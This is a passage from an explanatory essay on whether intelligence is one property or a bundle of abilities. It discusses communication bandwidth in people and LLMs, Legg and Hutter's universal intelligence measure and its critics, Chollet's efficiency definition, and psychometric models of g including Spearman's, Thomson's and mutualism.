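| Typing English | 10 | 10¹⁷ |
| Conversation, allowing for context | 13 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Speech, study of 17 languages | 39 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Lawrence's rounded figure | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Optic nerve of one eye, at most | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
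| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁸ |

Lawrence can fairly reply that the optic nerve isn't a channel to other people. But then the computer's network link may be the wrong comparison, since much of what it carries is also raw data.

The choice of channel matters even more for an LLM. Suppose an LLM uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. Each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If the LLM chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. The ratio is then about 10¹⁰ operations per bit. Faster hardware wouldn't change this ratio, because operations per second and tokens per second would rise together.

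Suppose the LLM runs on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and has a network link that carries 4 × 10¹¹ bits per second. The ratio measured at the link is 2,500, millions of times lower than at the text channel. The text channel's figure of 10¹⁰ is a minimum. Predictable text carries fewer than 17 bits per token, which raises the ratio, and if the LLM writes 1,000 tokens of working for every token the user sees, the ratio rises to at least 10¹³. That is still below Lawrence's figure for people, but a trillion times his figure for a computer.

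Lawrence's contrast does hold for copying. He remarks that a computer that became attached to another could download itself onto it. The LLM's 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would cross the network link in 4 seconds, and no person can copy their mind this way. But when the LLM talks with a user, it is "locked in" much as we are, because it can communicate only through a narrow stream of words. Lawrence's explanation of how computers differ from us therefore applies to only some of an LLM's channels.

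### Three rival accounts

Lawrence gives communication and computation separate places in his account. Other writers make one of them primary, or take communication out of intelligence altogether.

In *Intelligence as Computation* (2024), the roboticist Oliver Brock argues that intelligence is a subset of all computations. He wants to replace the many "intelligences" in his field, such as physical, embodied and morphological intelligence, with a single subject. He thinks they differ in the kind of computation each involves. Brock counts any physical process as computation if it contributes usefully to the agent's behaviour, including neural computation in a nervous system and mechanical computation in a body. For example, a soft robotic hand can manipulate an object with almost no digital computation because its designers chose materials that give way in the right places.

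Communication has no separate place in this account, perhaps only because Brock's idea of computation is so broad. Even the vibration of a speaker's vocal cords counts as computation, because it contributes to her behaviour. If everything useful that an agent does is computation, it isn't surprising that intelligence is computation too. To show that intelligence is one thing, Brock needs to find the properties that distinguish intelligent computations from others. He suggests a few, including the use of several kinds of computation at once, but admits that the list is speculative and declines to call his view a definition.

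Elena Esposito (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, separates communication from intelligence. She argues that systems such as ChatGPT have learned to take part in communication without becoming intelligent. Translation programs, for example, improved when programmers stopped trying to teach them grammar. The programs now look for regularities in a vast number of texts. They can translate from Chinese, though in her view they don't know the language.

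On the usual account of communication, a message succeeds if the receiver ends up with some of the information the sender had in mind. An algorithm that understands nothing has no such information to send. Esposito therefore uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's concept of communication, in which participants don't have to share any thoughts. Readers of Esposito's article use it to form their own thoughts, which will differ from hers, and the communication still succeeds. An algorithm can likewise be a communication partner if people can make something informative out of what it produces.

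This is a useful correction to counting bits, since the value of the hot drink in Willimon's scene lay almost entirely in how the partner interpreted it. But Esposito's claim that machines lack intelligence is less well supported. She says that we still don't know what intelligence is, yet also that "whatever intelligence is", machines haven't acquired it. Without a definition, it is hard to see how she can be sure. She also accepts that algorithms compute and combine information with surprising efficiency. If she is right, communication can occur without understanding, but she gives no example of communication without computation.

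In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human cleverness comes from sharing information in communities over generations rather than from the raw computing power of individual brains. They call such a community a collective brain. They point out that several people independently came up with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection, which suggests that the ideas needed for each were already circulating.

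Their best evidence comes from experiments in which each "generation" of participants learned a task from the one before, either tying rock-climbing knots or copying a complicated image with photo-editing software. In one condition, participants had access to more teachers from the previous generation. Both conditions had some naturally gifted participants, but only those with more teachers improved on the previous generation's best work. By the final generation, the worst performer in the condition with more teachers was better than the best performer in the other.

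These experiments vary the connections between people whose brains are much alike. They show that communication makes a large difference among humans, but not that it matters more than computing power in general, because they didn't vary computing power. Some computing power is also necessary, since a network of pocket calculators wouldn't invent the telephone however many connections each had. Henrich and Muthukrishna's evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. For instance, patents per person doubled in American counties in the two decades after the railway arrived, but railway companies may have preferred to build lines to places already growing.

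Henrich and Muthukrishna cite theory and experiments in which groups with too many connections between members innovate more slowly, because everyone adopts an early solution before a better one has had time to develop. Their example is the electric car, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but almost disappeared for a century after Ford's Model T beat it on price and range. If communication is a component of intelligence, at least for groups, more of it can sometimes make a group less intelligent.

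### Why neither works without the other

Computation and communication are hard to treat as separate components because each seems to involve the other. Deciding what to say is itself computation. Lawrence accepts this when he writes that using a narrow channel intelligently means choosing what to communicate, and when, based on a model of the world and of other people. The game of Twenty Questions, which Zheng and Meister mention, shows how much this computation can matter. Each answer is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit. A player who halves the remaining possibilities with every question can identify one item among about a million in twenty questions, while a player who names one item at a time may need almost a million. Both players use the same channel, so the difference comes entirely from the computation they use to choose their questions.

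Understanding a message also takes computation. With 26 letters and a space, English would need about 4.75 bits per character if nobody could predict any of the text. A sender and receiver who both know English well can do more computation to predict it, which reduces this to about 1 bit and lets them send almost five times as much text through the same channel.

Computation also depends on communication. Suppose that a thousand machines each hold a thousand numbers, and someone wants the sum of all million. Each machine can add up its own numbers, but none can find the total until the others have sent their sums. Most large computations require this kind of exchange between parts, including those in the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, roughly the information rate of a whole person's behaviour, and the brain has billions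 of neurons.

Brock goes further and suggests that intelligent computation depends on particularly rich communication between its parts. Software engineers usually fix in advance what each part of a program can pass to the others. This contains errors but makes the program brittle when conditions change. Living things seem more flexible. When biologists grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail, the eye's optic nerve grew to connect with the tadpole's nervous system, and the tadpole began to respond to light that the new eye detected.

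Whether a signal counts as communication or as part of a computation can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Two accountants who exchange figures are communicating, but for the firm that employs them, the exchange is a step in calculating its profit. Henrich and Muthukrishna similarly see innovation as something a network of people works out together. They also think the human brain grew larger mainly because natural selection favoured learning from others and passing on what was learned, so that even one person's computing power is largely for communication. What people learn from others then changes how they compute. Many societies traditionally had no exact numbers above three, and a child who learns to count and multiply from others can solve problems on her own that the cleverest adults in those societies could not.

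So a mind can't have either communication or computation while entirely lacking the other, but the two can still vary separately, as a rectangle's length and width can. An engineer can replace a computer's network link without changing its processor. A stroke cut Bauby's rate of communication but, by his own account and Lawrence's, didn't slow his thoughts.

Communication is easiest to separate from computation when it means channel capacity, but channel capacity is a poor candidate for a component of intelligence, which is a problem for the bundle view. Bauby didn't become less intelligent when he lost the use of his voice, and a faster internet connection doesn't make a computer more intelligent. Skill at communicating, which includes knowing what the listener already believes and what to leave out, is a much better candidate. But that skill consists largely of computation, so a profile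 that scored the two separately would count some of the same ability twice. Channel capacity has a stronger claim to be a component of a group's intelligence, because a group works things out partly through the links between its members.

S.A. lost most of his language but could still multiply on paper, so at least one kind of computation can survive severe damage to one kind of communication. A bundle view could therefore list particular abilities, such as calculating or following spoken sentences, each of which mixes computing and exchanging information differently. "Communication" and "computation" are too broad to be items on that list.

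## The case that intelligence is one thing

On the unity view, abilities such as calculating and following speech count as parts of intelligence because they are connected to a single property. A list of abilities doesn't explain why it includes these but leaves out digesting food and fighting off infections, which some people also do better than others. Some supporters of the view think the property is a kind of success, and others think it is a kind of efficiency. A more modest version holds only that "intelligence" is one useful concept. All three versions allow the mind to have many parts.

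### Success at reaching goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They compare this with a statement signed by 52 experts, which describes intelligence as a very general capability involving reasoning, planning, problem solving, abstract thought and learning. An agent that lacked any of these would achieve fewer goals, so the definition covers them all indirectly. But Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, not the capacities themselves, so another agent might achieve the same effect with capacities that humans don't have.

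This gives them an advantage over Gardner, who had to defend eight criteria and then each item on his list. Under their definition, an ability matters to the extent that it helps an agent succeed, so nobody has to decide in advance how many abilities there are.

To turn the definition into a formula, they imagine an agent interacting with an environment. Each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward is a number that shows how good the agent's situation is. It replaces instructions, which many agents wouldn't understand, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, its best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, it will do better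 if it notices the bias and changes its guess.

The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The set E contains every such rule that a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
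- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular *reference machine*, a theoretical computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
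- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's total score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. When testers ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, they expect 10, even though a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

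The weights also separate intelligence from luck. In one example, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note only if you answer yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible person will answer yes to the thirteenth, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A person who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed, given what it knows, even if they sometimes fail. A game with a deadly exception in round thirteen takes a longer program to describe than one without it, so it gets less weight, and the lucky player's survival adds little to their measured intelligence.

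Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it plays superb chess but can do nothing else. The pocket calculator would presumably do badly for the same reason. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher than Deep Blue, because that method works at least a little in a great many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI. Nor could a computer calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

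Legg and Hutter don't know how well humans would score on their measure, but they suggest we may not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. If so, the measure would differ considerably from the ordinary meaning of intelligence, which is not necessarily a fault. As Chen recounts, Carnap thought a scientific concept could depart from the everyday one if it was more useful. Zoologists improved the concept of a fish by excluding whales, although many people had counted whales as fish.

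### The effect of the weights

The choice of reference machine can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B has 0.3 and 0.9. If the shortest programs for the environments are 2 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/8 = 0.2375 and B scores 0.3/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.1875. On another machine, with a different programming language, the lengths might be swapped, and B would then score higher, with 0.2625 to A's 0.1375.

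| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with complexities 2 and 3 | Score with complexities 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2375 | 0.1375 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1875 | 0.2625 |

A leads on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change in this way. Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any object's complexity, equal to the length of a program that simulates the old machine on the new one. This hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a billion bits, but the simplest environments have most of the weight, and in the example a difference of one bit was enough to change the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

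Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without such a restriction the effect can be almost as large as the scale allows. They start with an AIXI designed for one machine and look at its first action. They then describe an environment that gives no further reward to an agent that takes this action, and full reward forever to any other agent. They can choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

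A defender of the measure can say that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they can't say what a natural one would be. They describe how Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but failed because the calculation has no stable result. Another idea is to allow only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. That limits how much the choice of machine can change the results, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

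Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, so we can't use that test to rank agents by intelligence without weights. Whenever two agents would choose differently, some environment brings them to that choice and then rewards one of them forever and the other never. The game with the gunman is a milder case, where the less intelligent player does better.

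Kelly's argument against "smarter than humans" depended on the premise that no AI will do everything better than we do. If "everything" includes every computable environment, this result makes his premise true, but in that sense no adult does everything better than a newborn baby either. Any useful comparison of intelligence therefore has to ignore some environments or give them very little weight, and a machine could in principle beat us in all the others.

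Legg and Hutter's score therefore has the same form as a weighted average of a profile, with environments in place of components. Their measure is more unified than Gardner's list because it scores every environment in the same unit, expected reward, whereas composing music and proving theorems have no common unit. But a common unit doesn't determine the weights, so the claim about comparison still applies to their measure.

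### What belongs to the agent

The informal definition also seems too broad. A billion dollars would help you achieve far more of your goals in a wide range of environments, but it wouldn't make you more intelligent. The online essay *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* raises this objection and gives physical strength, attractiveness, charisma and friends in high places as further examples.

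A reader replied that money is part of the state of the world, not part of the agent. The formula tests the same agent in every environment, and the agent carries only its way of choosing actions from one to the next, not its bank balance. The essayist answered that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person just as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body. The reader conceded that the boundary is less clear when an agent is physically part of its environment, but pointed out that the formula evaluates algorithms, which may have social skills or learn them easily but can't be physically strong.

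This reply works for the formula. It also explains why Bauby's stroke didn't make him less intelligent, since he lost ways of acting but not his way of choosing among those he had left. Skill at being understood, unlike channel capacity, is part of the agent, and it raises the agent's score wherever there are others to talk to. The informal definition still needs a restriction like this, because it refers only to an ability to achieve goals.

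The essay suggests another way to distinguish intelligence from other things that help an agent succeed. Intelligence helps an agent choose good plans as well as carry them out, while money and strength mainly help it carry out the plans it already has. A charity whose project does more harm than good will do even more harm with a larger budget, but it might change course if its managers became more intelligent. On this proposal, intelligence is one of several capacities that contribute to success, so it isn't the same thing as success.

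John McCarthy's definition similarly counts only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. This restriction excludes the billion dollars, but it is only as clear as the idea of computation. If Brock is right that the soft materials in a robotic hand compute, some of what we would call physical ability counts as intelligence again.

McCarthy's definition also assumes that we can tell what has a goal. The computer scientist Rich Sutton addressed this in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*. Sutton borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who lives in a house can best understand the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while someone repairing it can best understand it as a mechanism. If having a goal depends on the observer,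 so does success at reaching it. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by having the environment supply the reward, whatever the agent may want. As a result, an agent with no interest in the reward would get a low score, however cleverly it pursued something else.

### Efficiency in learning

Lawrence measures intelligence by how few resources an agent uses to reach a given goal. Legg and Hutter object to definitions of this kind. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They therefore leave computing resources out of their measure, although an agent that learns quickly from its observations will usually collect more reward.

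Legg and Hutter would call even an enormous look-up table intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments, because they don't care how a system succeeds. They were replying to the philosopher Ned Block, who had imagined a machine that could hold a convincing conversation only because it stored a sensible answer to everything anyone might say. Block thought it obvious that such a machine had no intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that a table could, in theory, come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. It would only have to store AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period, because later rewards would hardly affect the total.

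François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, rejected this kind of success as a measure of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A high score may therefore reflect what they supplied and be little evidence that the system can cope with anything new. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. In outline, his measure rises with the skill a system reaches and how far it had to generalise beyond what it had seen, and falls with the relevant knowledge it started with and the experience it needed.

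Suppose two programs reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5,000. If both started with no relevant knowledge, the first program used a hundredth of the experience. But if its developer had already given it knowledge worth 4,950 practice games, the two programs had the same total help, and the apparent difference in efficiency disappears. Applying Chollet's definition therefore requires an account of the knowledge a system started with as well as a record of its training. Such an account is hard to give for a person, whose knowledge comes from evolution, upbringing and practice at other games.

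Drexler distinguishes two meanings of intelligence, learning and doing. Chollet keeps only learning, so by his definition the calculator has no intelligence. He has a good reason to leave out doing for machines, because their developers can add skills at will, but this is less convincing for people. We would normally call an elderly judge intelligent for the quality of her judgements, even if she was slow to learn a new filing system.

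Chollet's measure also averages over tasks. A person may pick up languages quickly and musical instruments slowly, so her overall efficiency depends on which tasks we include and how much each counts. Chollet chose a range based on what humans can do, because he thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks. His range excludes the strange environments in Leike and Hutter's proofs, but it makes his measure less suitable for comparing a squirrel with a chess program.

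### Prediction and benefit

Chen wants a definition of intelligence that gives "more intelligent" the same meaning whether we are comparing two people or two AI agents. He examines six candidates, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, and thinks the ability to predict comes closest. Prediction seems to be involved in almost every ability usually listed as part of intelligence. Understanding a sentence, planning a journey and playing chess all require anticipating what comes next.

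However, an agent could predict well without benefiting from it, such as someone who correctly forecasts a flood but stays in the basement. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions ("gainability").

This single definition has two parts that can vary separately. If P predicts better than Q but benefits less from its predictions, we can't say which is more intelligent until we know how to combine the two abilities. Suppose P scores 0.9 for prediction and 0.3 for benefit, while Q scores 0.5 and 0.6. P ranks higher if we add the scores (1.2 to 1.1), but Q does if we multiply them (0.30 to 0.27). Multiplication suits the flood example better, because a perfect forecast that brings no benefit would then score zero.

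Chen could avoid the problem by measuring only how much an agent benefits from predicting. Prediction would then be a means to success, and his definition would be close to Legg and Hutter's. Otherwise, his definition makes intelligence a bundle of two components, though a much smaller bundle than Gardner's.

Chen follows Carnap in asking whether a definition is satisfactory rather than whether it is right. Carnap judges a definition by its similarity to ordinary use, exactness, simplicity, and fruitfulness, meaning how far the concept helps scientists state general laws. If these are the right tests, one can defend the unity view by showing that a single concept of intelligence is useful, without discovering a single hidden thing behind it.

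### A useful concept

The blogger Scott Alexander defends this modest version in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wants to show that an "intelligence explosion" is a coherent idea, but his account of concepts doesn't depend on that. He thinks ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations. When we say the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, we mean that he could lift heavier weights, grip harder, beat her at wrestling and so on. We use one word because these facts usually go together and listing them all would take too long.

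"Intelligence" works the same way, he argues. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler because he was better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how things work. We don't have to suppose that he had more of some mysterious substance. But we may be unable to say whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven, since one was better at physics and the other at composing. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Tyson was stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, if one was the better boxer and the other could lift more.

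Alexander also says that the concept of strength would be useless if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped in a fight. He argues that intelligence is no worse a concept than strength. By his figures, verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, while grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76. But grip in the left and right hands is close to being the same ability measured twice. Comparing arm strength with leg strength would be a fairer test, and would probably produce a lower correlation.

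A correlation of 0.72 leaves room for many exceptions. If both scores follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the same person will be ahead on both tests about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. In the other 24% of pairs, each person is ahead on one test, as with Einstein and Beethoven. Correlation matters more as the number of tests grows. With ten unrelated tests, one person would lead on all ten in only about one pair in 500, so we could almost never call someone "more intelligent" without deciding how much weight to give each test.

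Alexander makes a similar point about the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, who he says scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is reasonable to be surprised that the best chess player in the world probably scored lower than some professors at his local university, and also reasonable to be surprised that someone selected only for chess scored in the top 1% on a test of other things.

He accepts the weak bundle view, agreeing that intelligence consists of different abilities, that strength in one sometimes comes without strength in another, and that some pairs of people can't be ranked. He rejects only Loukides's strong view that the word "intelligence" is not useful. His argument doesn't depend on whether a general factor or something else explains the correlations.

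How strongly abilities correlate depends on the population. Alexander extends his argument beyond people by pointing out that humans are better than chimpanzees at both halves of the SAT, and that GPT-4, an LLM released in 2023, was better at both than the earlier GPT-2. But the correlation would be weaker if we included pocket calculators and chess computers, which excel at one task and often can't do any other. He allows for some exceptions of this kind, such as birds that navigate by instinct. His defence of the word "intelligence" is therefore strongest for groups in which abilities go together, and engineers can always build machines that don't belong to such a group.

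### One kind of behaviour, many mechanisms

The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo defends a single concept of intelligence that is meant to cover animals and machines as well as people. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, admits that he feels the attraction of abolishing the concept, given that researchers have spent a century disagreeing about it. But he finds that most of their definitions mention at least one of the same four features, and he uses all four. An intelligent system behaves, often enough, in ways that are

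- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, changing appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, changing appropriately in the light of past experience.

Coelho Mollo leaves mechanisms out of this description so that it doesn't favour humans over other species or living things over machines. He expects different systems to produce intelligent behaviour in different ways. An animal that finds its way around a large territory and deals with many companions may need only something like a mental map. Behaviour as varied as ours may require ideas that we can recombine almost without limit, as we do with words. He can therefore accept the claim about mechanisms, including everything Minsky wrote about agents, and still say that all these systems are intelligent in the same sense.

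He thinks the concept of intelligence is useful because it marks out something between cognition and rationality, though he doesn't claim that intelligence is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone finds it useful. Cognition includes automatic processes like simple perception, and perhaps some of what goes on in bacteria. Rationality involves meeting a standard of correct or optimal choice. Deep Blue could be rational about chess without being intelligent, because its behaviour wasn't general.

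A description of intelligence based on behaviour is hard to apply to people who can hardly act at all. Coelho Mollo discusses patients who are permanently locked in, and says we must rely on other evidence, such as whether they belong to a kind that typically behaves intelligently, or whether they still have dispositions they can't show. This gives the right answer for someone like Bauby, but it looks beyond behaviour.

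The four features can also occur in different degrees and combinations. Coelho Mollo calls them a cluster of concepts that help to define one another, so he wouldn't regard them as separate abilities. But Drexler's person with amnesia may behave in general, flexible and goal-directed ways while hardly adapting to recent events, and another system may adapt very well within a narrow range of tasks. Both might behave intelligently "often enough" to count as intelligent. To say which is more intelligent, we would have to decide how to weigh generality against adaptivity.

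## Why human test scores rise and fall together

Scott Alexander's defence of the word "intelligence" depends on people's abilities being correlated, whatever the cause. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that, among pupils at a village school and a more exclusive one, those who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Hundreds of later studies found the same pattern, called the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

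### From one factor to three levels

Spearman explained why scores on different tests rise and fall together by proposing that each score reflects one general factor and a part specific to that test. His evidence included the sizes of the correlations as well as their signs. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.9 with the general factor and mental rotation correlates at 0.6. If the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with the factor. A third test that correlates at 0.8 with the factor will then correlate at 0.72 with vocabulary and 0.48 with rotation. For a fourth test that correlates at 0.5 with the factor, the correlations will be 0.45 and 0.30. In both cases vocabulary's correlation is one and a half times as high as rotation's. Spearman called this pattern of constant ratios a hierarchy and took it as the sign of a general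 factor.

A single general factor didn't fit larger sets of tests as well. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more closely with each other than either does with mental rotation or spatial navigation, which form a second cluster. A single factor can't produce two clusters, so in 1938 Louis Thurstone replaced the general factor with seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He first treated these abilities as uncorrelated, meaning that a person's score on one would not predict their score on another. But they turned out to correlate, and he revised his model. A general factor could now explain the correlations between abilities, as Spearman's had explained the correlations between tests.

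Spearman's and Thurstone's ideas are therefore compatible if the abilities form a hierarchy, as *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) points out. John Carroll found such a hierarchy when he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data for a 1993 book. Psychologists later merged his results with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. *More Than “Just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as usually having three levels, with *g* at the top, broad groups of similar abilities below it and narrower abilities at the bottom. Two of the broad abilities come from Cattell. Fluid ability is skill at solving new problems that require little prior knowledge, and crystallized ability is skill that depends on knowledge, such as vocabulary. Fluid ability tends to decline with age while crystallized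 ability grows, so a person's total score can stay the same while both change.

Kovacs and Conway cite two estimates, 40% and 50%, of the share of variance that *g* accounts for in large and varied sets of tests. If every test loaded equally on *g*, these estimates would imply correlations of 0.4 and 0.5 between any two tests. Real correlations are higher between similar tests and lower between dissimilar ones.

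Carroll (1994) gives a similar-sounding figure with a different denominator. He found that *g* contributes only a little more than half of the variance that a test shares with other tests. Suppose a test owed 40% of its variance to *g*, 35% to broader and narrower group abilities, and 25% to things unique to it. Then *g* would account for 40/75, or 53%, of the shared variance. He concluded that the abilities lower in the hierarchy can matter almost as much as *g*.

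### One underlying ability

The simplest explanation of the positive manifold is that people have a single general ability and use it in every test. The evidence for *g* is broad. Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014), in *A comment on “Fractionating Intelligence” and the peer review process*, say that different statistical methods give very similar general factors if the tests and the people taking them are varied enough. They add that *g* predicts many outcomes in life and that genes are an important reason people differ in it.

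But a total that combined many separate abilities could also be stable, heritable and useful for prediction, so none of this requires a single ability. Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, it is mathematically certain that one can extract a factor that correlates positively with every test. Finding a general factor in another set of tests is therefore not a further discovery, and the explanation has to account for the positive correlations themselves.

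They also distinguish two claims about an imaginary test-taker, John. The first is that he used his general intelligence to answer both the vocabulary and the rotation questions. The second is that if he does better than most people on vocabulary, he will probably do better than most on rotation. Correlations across people support only the second claim.

Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, agreed that it isn't a mental process. He thought it reflected a property that affects all mental processes, such as how fast the brain works. This is a better version of the one-cause explanation because it allows John to use quite different processes for words and shapes. Similarly, a slow processor slows down every program on a computer, even though the programs do different things. But the property is hard to find. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of the white matter, the brain's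 long-distance wiring, a promising candidate, but report that it explains only 10% of the variance in *g*. They also cite evidence that attention explains much of the relationship between speed and IQ.

### Many small elements

Godfrey Thomson, who argued with Spearman for decades, showed that test scores could all correlate positively without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements, or "bonds", and that each test uses a random sample of them.

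Suppose there are 1,000 elements. They vary equally across people, and a person's strength in one gives no clue to their strength in any other. One test uses 600 of the elements, chosen at random, and another uses 400. On average the two tests will have 240 elements in common, because the second test will include 40% of the 600. If a score is the sum of the elements that a test uses, the correlation is the number in common divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

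240 / √(600 × 400) = √0.24 ≈ 0.49.

A single factor with loadings of 0.7 would give the same correlation. The match extends to any number of tests. If two tests use proportions *p* and *q* of the elements, their correlation is √*p* × √*q*, which has the same form as a product of two loadings. Each test's loading is simply the square root of the proportion it uses. Four tests that use 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the elements would have these correlations:

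| | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | – | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| **60%** | 0.69 | – | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| **40%** | 0.57 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| **20%** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | – |

A researcher who knew only this table could fit a one-factor model to it perfectly. The factor would have loadings of 0.89, 0.77, 0.63 and 0.45 and would account for 50% of the variance, about as much as *g* does in real data. The table also has Spearman's constant ratios.

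Thomson made this point in 1916 with ten artificial tests, each using between 20 and 1,500 factors. The tests had no general factor, but their correlations still formed a hierarchy. He reported an average discrepancy of 0.016 and calculated that reducing ordinary sampling error to about that size would take over 1,000 cases.

A general factor therefore shows that test scores aren't independent, but it doesn't establish that a single mechanism produces them, and better statistics won't settle the matter. Kovacs and Conway quote a 2009 analysis by Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, who found "no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" models. *Measuring mental capacity* also treats the models as statistically indistinguishable, though they have radically different implications for how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of online notes, tentatively suggests a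 test. Without noise, a one-factor model would put everyone's scores along a single line, whereas Thomson's elements could put them almost anywhere. But Spearman assumed that each test also draws on its own specific skill, which would move people off the line too.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. The example partly supports this. A person's total across all 1,000 elements correlates with the 600-element test at √0.6, or 0.77, which is exactly that test's loading. Among people with the same total, the tests would on average be uncorrelated. The total therefore has the statistical properties of *g*, and someone could reasonably call it general ability, though it would still be a sum of many elements rather than a process. Tredoux also notes that Thomson explicitly declined to claim that his model described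 how the mind physically works, so its main value is as a counterexample.

### Growth and overlap

In Thomson's model, the elements never affect one another. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities are separate at first but help each other grow, a process called mutualism. A child with a larger vocabulary finds books easier to read, and reading more books teaches her more words.

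Their model follows the abilities over time with equations that biologists use for interacting species. A simplified version shows where the growth ends up. Suppose each ability has its own limit, set independently of the other's, and gains a quarter of the level that the other reaches:

final vocabulary = vocabulary limit + 0.25 × final reading

final reading = reading limit + 0.25 × final vocabulary

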